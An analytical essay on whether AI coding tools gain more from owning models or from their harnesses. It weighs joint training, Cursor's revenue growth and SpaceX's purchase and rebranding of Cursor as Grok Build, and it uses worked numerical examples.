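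4. Developers repeat this with many other tasks.

The model can learn the tools' names, the exact format of an edit, how many results a search returns, and what the harness leaves out when it shortens the history. A popular product could provide another training signal. Cursor, for example, already measures how much of its agent's code users keep. A company without many users can't collect that kind of data.

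Several companies build models this way or could start to. An OpenAI engineer has said the company trains its Codex models for the Codex harness. SpaceX can now develop Grok and Cursor's harness together, and IDC argues that this can produce advantages that are harder to get when separate companies make the model and the harness. But IDC gives no measurements and doesn't think OpenAI, SpaceX or Anthropic has a decisive lead.

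Most controlled comparisons don't show first-party tools getting clearly better results from their own models than other harnesses do, though they should if joint training gave a large advantage. On hard bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved no more in Claude Code than in a plain loop of about 100 lines, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's harness.

The largest losses came from poor matches between model and harness, such as Kimi K2.7 and MiniMax M3 in Codex. A third-party tool maker can avoid some of these losses without training its own model by adapting the harness to each model it supports, for instance by using the edit format that model handles best. This takes engineering work for each model but costs far less than training a competitive one.

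Joint training also has to make up for any gap in ability. Suppose the best rented model solves 80% of tasks in a company's harness, and the company's own model would solve 70% without joint training. The company gets better results from its own model only if joint training adds more than 10 percentage points.

SpaceX started far behind. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Grok 4.3 completed only about a fifth as many tasks as GPT-5.5 in the same harness. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are newer, and IDC says Grok 4.6 has gained "meaningful adoption" among Cursor's users and that the industry underestimates it. But people may choose a model because it is cheap or because the tool puts it first in the menu, so adoption is weak evidence that Grok has caught up.

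A weaker model can still be worth owning if it lowers costs. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month, and the tool maker spends $70 of it on rented models and keeps $30. If the company's own model can do half the work for $10 instead of $35, the total cost falls to $45 and the company keeps $55. The customer may not notice a difference if the company's model handles routine work, such as small edits or searching the code.

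### What does Cursor's growth prove?

Cursor's annual revenue rate rose from about $2 billion in April to about $4.6 billion in late summer, an increase of 2.3 times. It would be tempting to treat this as proof that customers preferred its product. But revenue depends on several things:

revenue = number of customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

If the price rose by 50% and use per customer by 30%, the number of customers would need to rise by only 18% to produce the same growth (1.5 × 1.3 × 1.18 ≈ 2.3). These percentages are invented, but Cursor did raise some customers' bills in 2026, and some of those customers moved to Claude Code or considered it. Use per customer can also rise without any change to the product, because a more capable model can take on longer tasks, which use more tokens.

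Cursor's models, prices and owner all changed within a few months, so revenue figures alone can't separate their effects. Grok 4.5 came out in July, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. SpaceX could also offer Cursor to its existing customers, which would help sales without making the tool better.

The figures from before and after the purchase also measure different things. The $2 billion in April was a run rate, which projects a short period's revenue over a whole year, while the $608 million was revenue from a specific period after the sale. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) lists the Cursor acquisition among the reasons for SpaceX's $7.6 billion in quarterly AI revenue, along with Grok and leases of computing power. If all of Cursor's revenue counts as AI revenue, Cursor contributed about 8% of the total, although SpaceX owned it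 for only about half the quarter.

Comparing Cursor's revenue with that of Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot is harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI include their coding agents in subscriptions that also cover their chatbots, so any figure for coding alone depends on how they divide the price. Adding up companies' revenue can also count the same money twice. If a customer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it to use Claude, the two companies together report $160 in revenue from $100 of spending. Comparing revenue would then overstate Cursor's size relative to Claude Code, because Cursor keeps only $40 after paying Anthropic.

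Surveys avoid some of these problems, but their results depend on the question asked. Suppose that out of 100 developers, 60 use Claude Code and 50 use Cursor, including 30 who use both. Claude Code has more users, but if 25 of those 30 mainly use Cursor, then Cursor is the main tool of 45 developers and Claude Code of 35. A survey only about tools would also not show that many people in both groups may be using the same Claude model.

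The months when OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor allow a better test of how much the model matters to customers. SpaceX could compare customers who had mostly used OpenAI's models with similar customers who had mostly used Claude. If, for example, 10% of the OpenAI users and 6% of the Claude users left between September and December, the four-point difference would be a rough estimate of the share of OpenAI users who left because of the missing models. The estimate might be too high, because the announcement could also have driven away people who feared losing access later. The comparison would still be more informative than total revenue, because both groups used the same editor from the same owner over the same months.

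### Two readings of the acquisition

People who think the product matters most can cite the acquisition as strong evidence. SpaceX already had the Grok models, one of the world's largest supercomputers and its own terminal coding tool, and it still paid $60 billion for Cursor. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) describes how SpaceX then kept Cursor's harness and put it into its own terminal tool. SpaceX gave up the Cursor name less than four months after the purchase, so it probably did not pay mainly for the brand.

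But the price covers the engineers, a large group of paying customers, and possibly usage records that could help train Grok, as well as the harness. Under the April terms, SpaceX would pay $10 billion for joint work if it didn't buy Cursor, which suggests that it put a high value on Cursor's help with building models. Part of that sum may have been compensation for not going ahead with the purchase, so it may overstate the value of that help.

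SpaceX also paid in shares, which investors valued very highly. PitchBook cites a rumored valuation of $2 trillion, or 125 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $16 billion. At that valuation, the $60 billion price was 3% of SpaceX's value, while Cursor's $2 billion run rate equaled 12.5% of SpaceX's revenue. The deal could therefore look cheap to SpaceX even if Cursor was worth much less than $60 billion in cash. PitchBook is skeptical of the valuation. It values SpaceX's core business at about $1.5 trillion and attributes the rest to a "narrative premium" based mostly on xAI.

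A high price for the product today also doesn't mean its advantage will last. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX says a small team using many agents took weeks, rather than the expected months, to rewrite the window where users manage their agents. The new window responds three times as fast and can handle hundreds of agents at once. If a team can rebuild a major part of a coding tool that quickly, a competitor may be able to copy it quickly too.

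Customers can also switch tools more easily than before. 凤凰网 reports that Grok Build's terminal version can import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions that began in Claude Code or Codex. SpaceX added these features to attract its competitors' customers, but competitors can build the same features to attract Grok Build's.

For people who think the model matters most, the important fact is that Cursor agreed to the deal. It had more than a million daily users and one of the most widely used harnesses, but it joined a company with a supercomputer to build models. On this reading, Cursor's owners expected that if they kept renting models, their profits would be thin or their suppliers could improve their own tools at Cursor's expense.

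The sale is weak evidence that Cursor needed a model of its own to survive. Owners may accept $60 billion for a company that would have done well on its own, and Cursor had reached $2 billion in annual revenue while renting its leading models. The joint work on Grok 4.5 also finished before SpaceX owned Cursor, so a partnership might have been enough to give Cursor a model designed for its harness.

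Grok has not replaced the rented models either. SpaceX kept Anthropic's and Google's models in Grok Build and negotiated for months to keep OpenAI's. If Grok alone satisfied its customers, SpaceX would have had much less reason to buy models from companies that sell competing tools.
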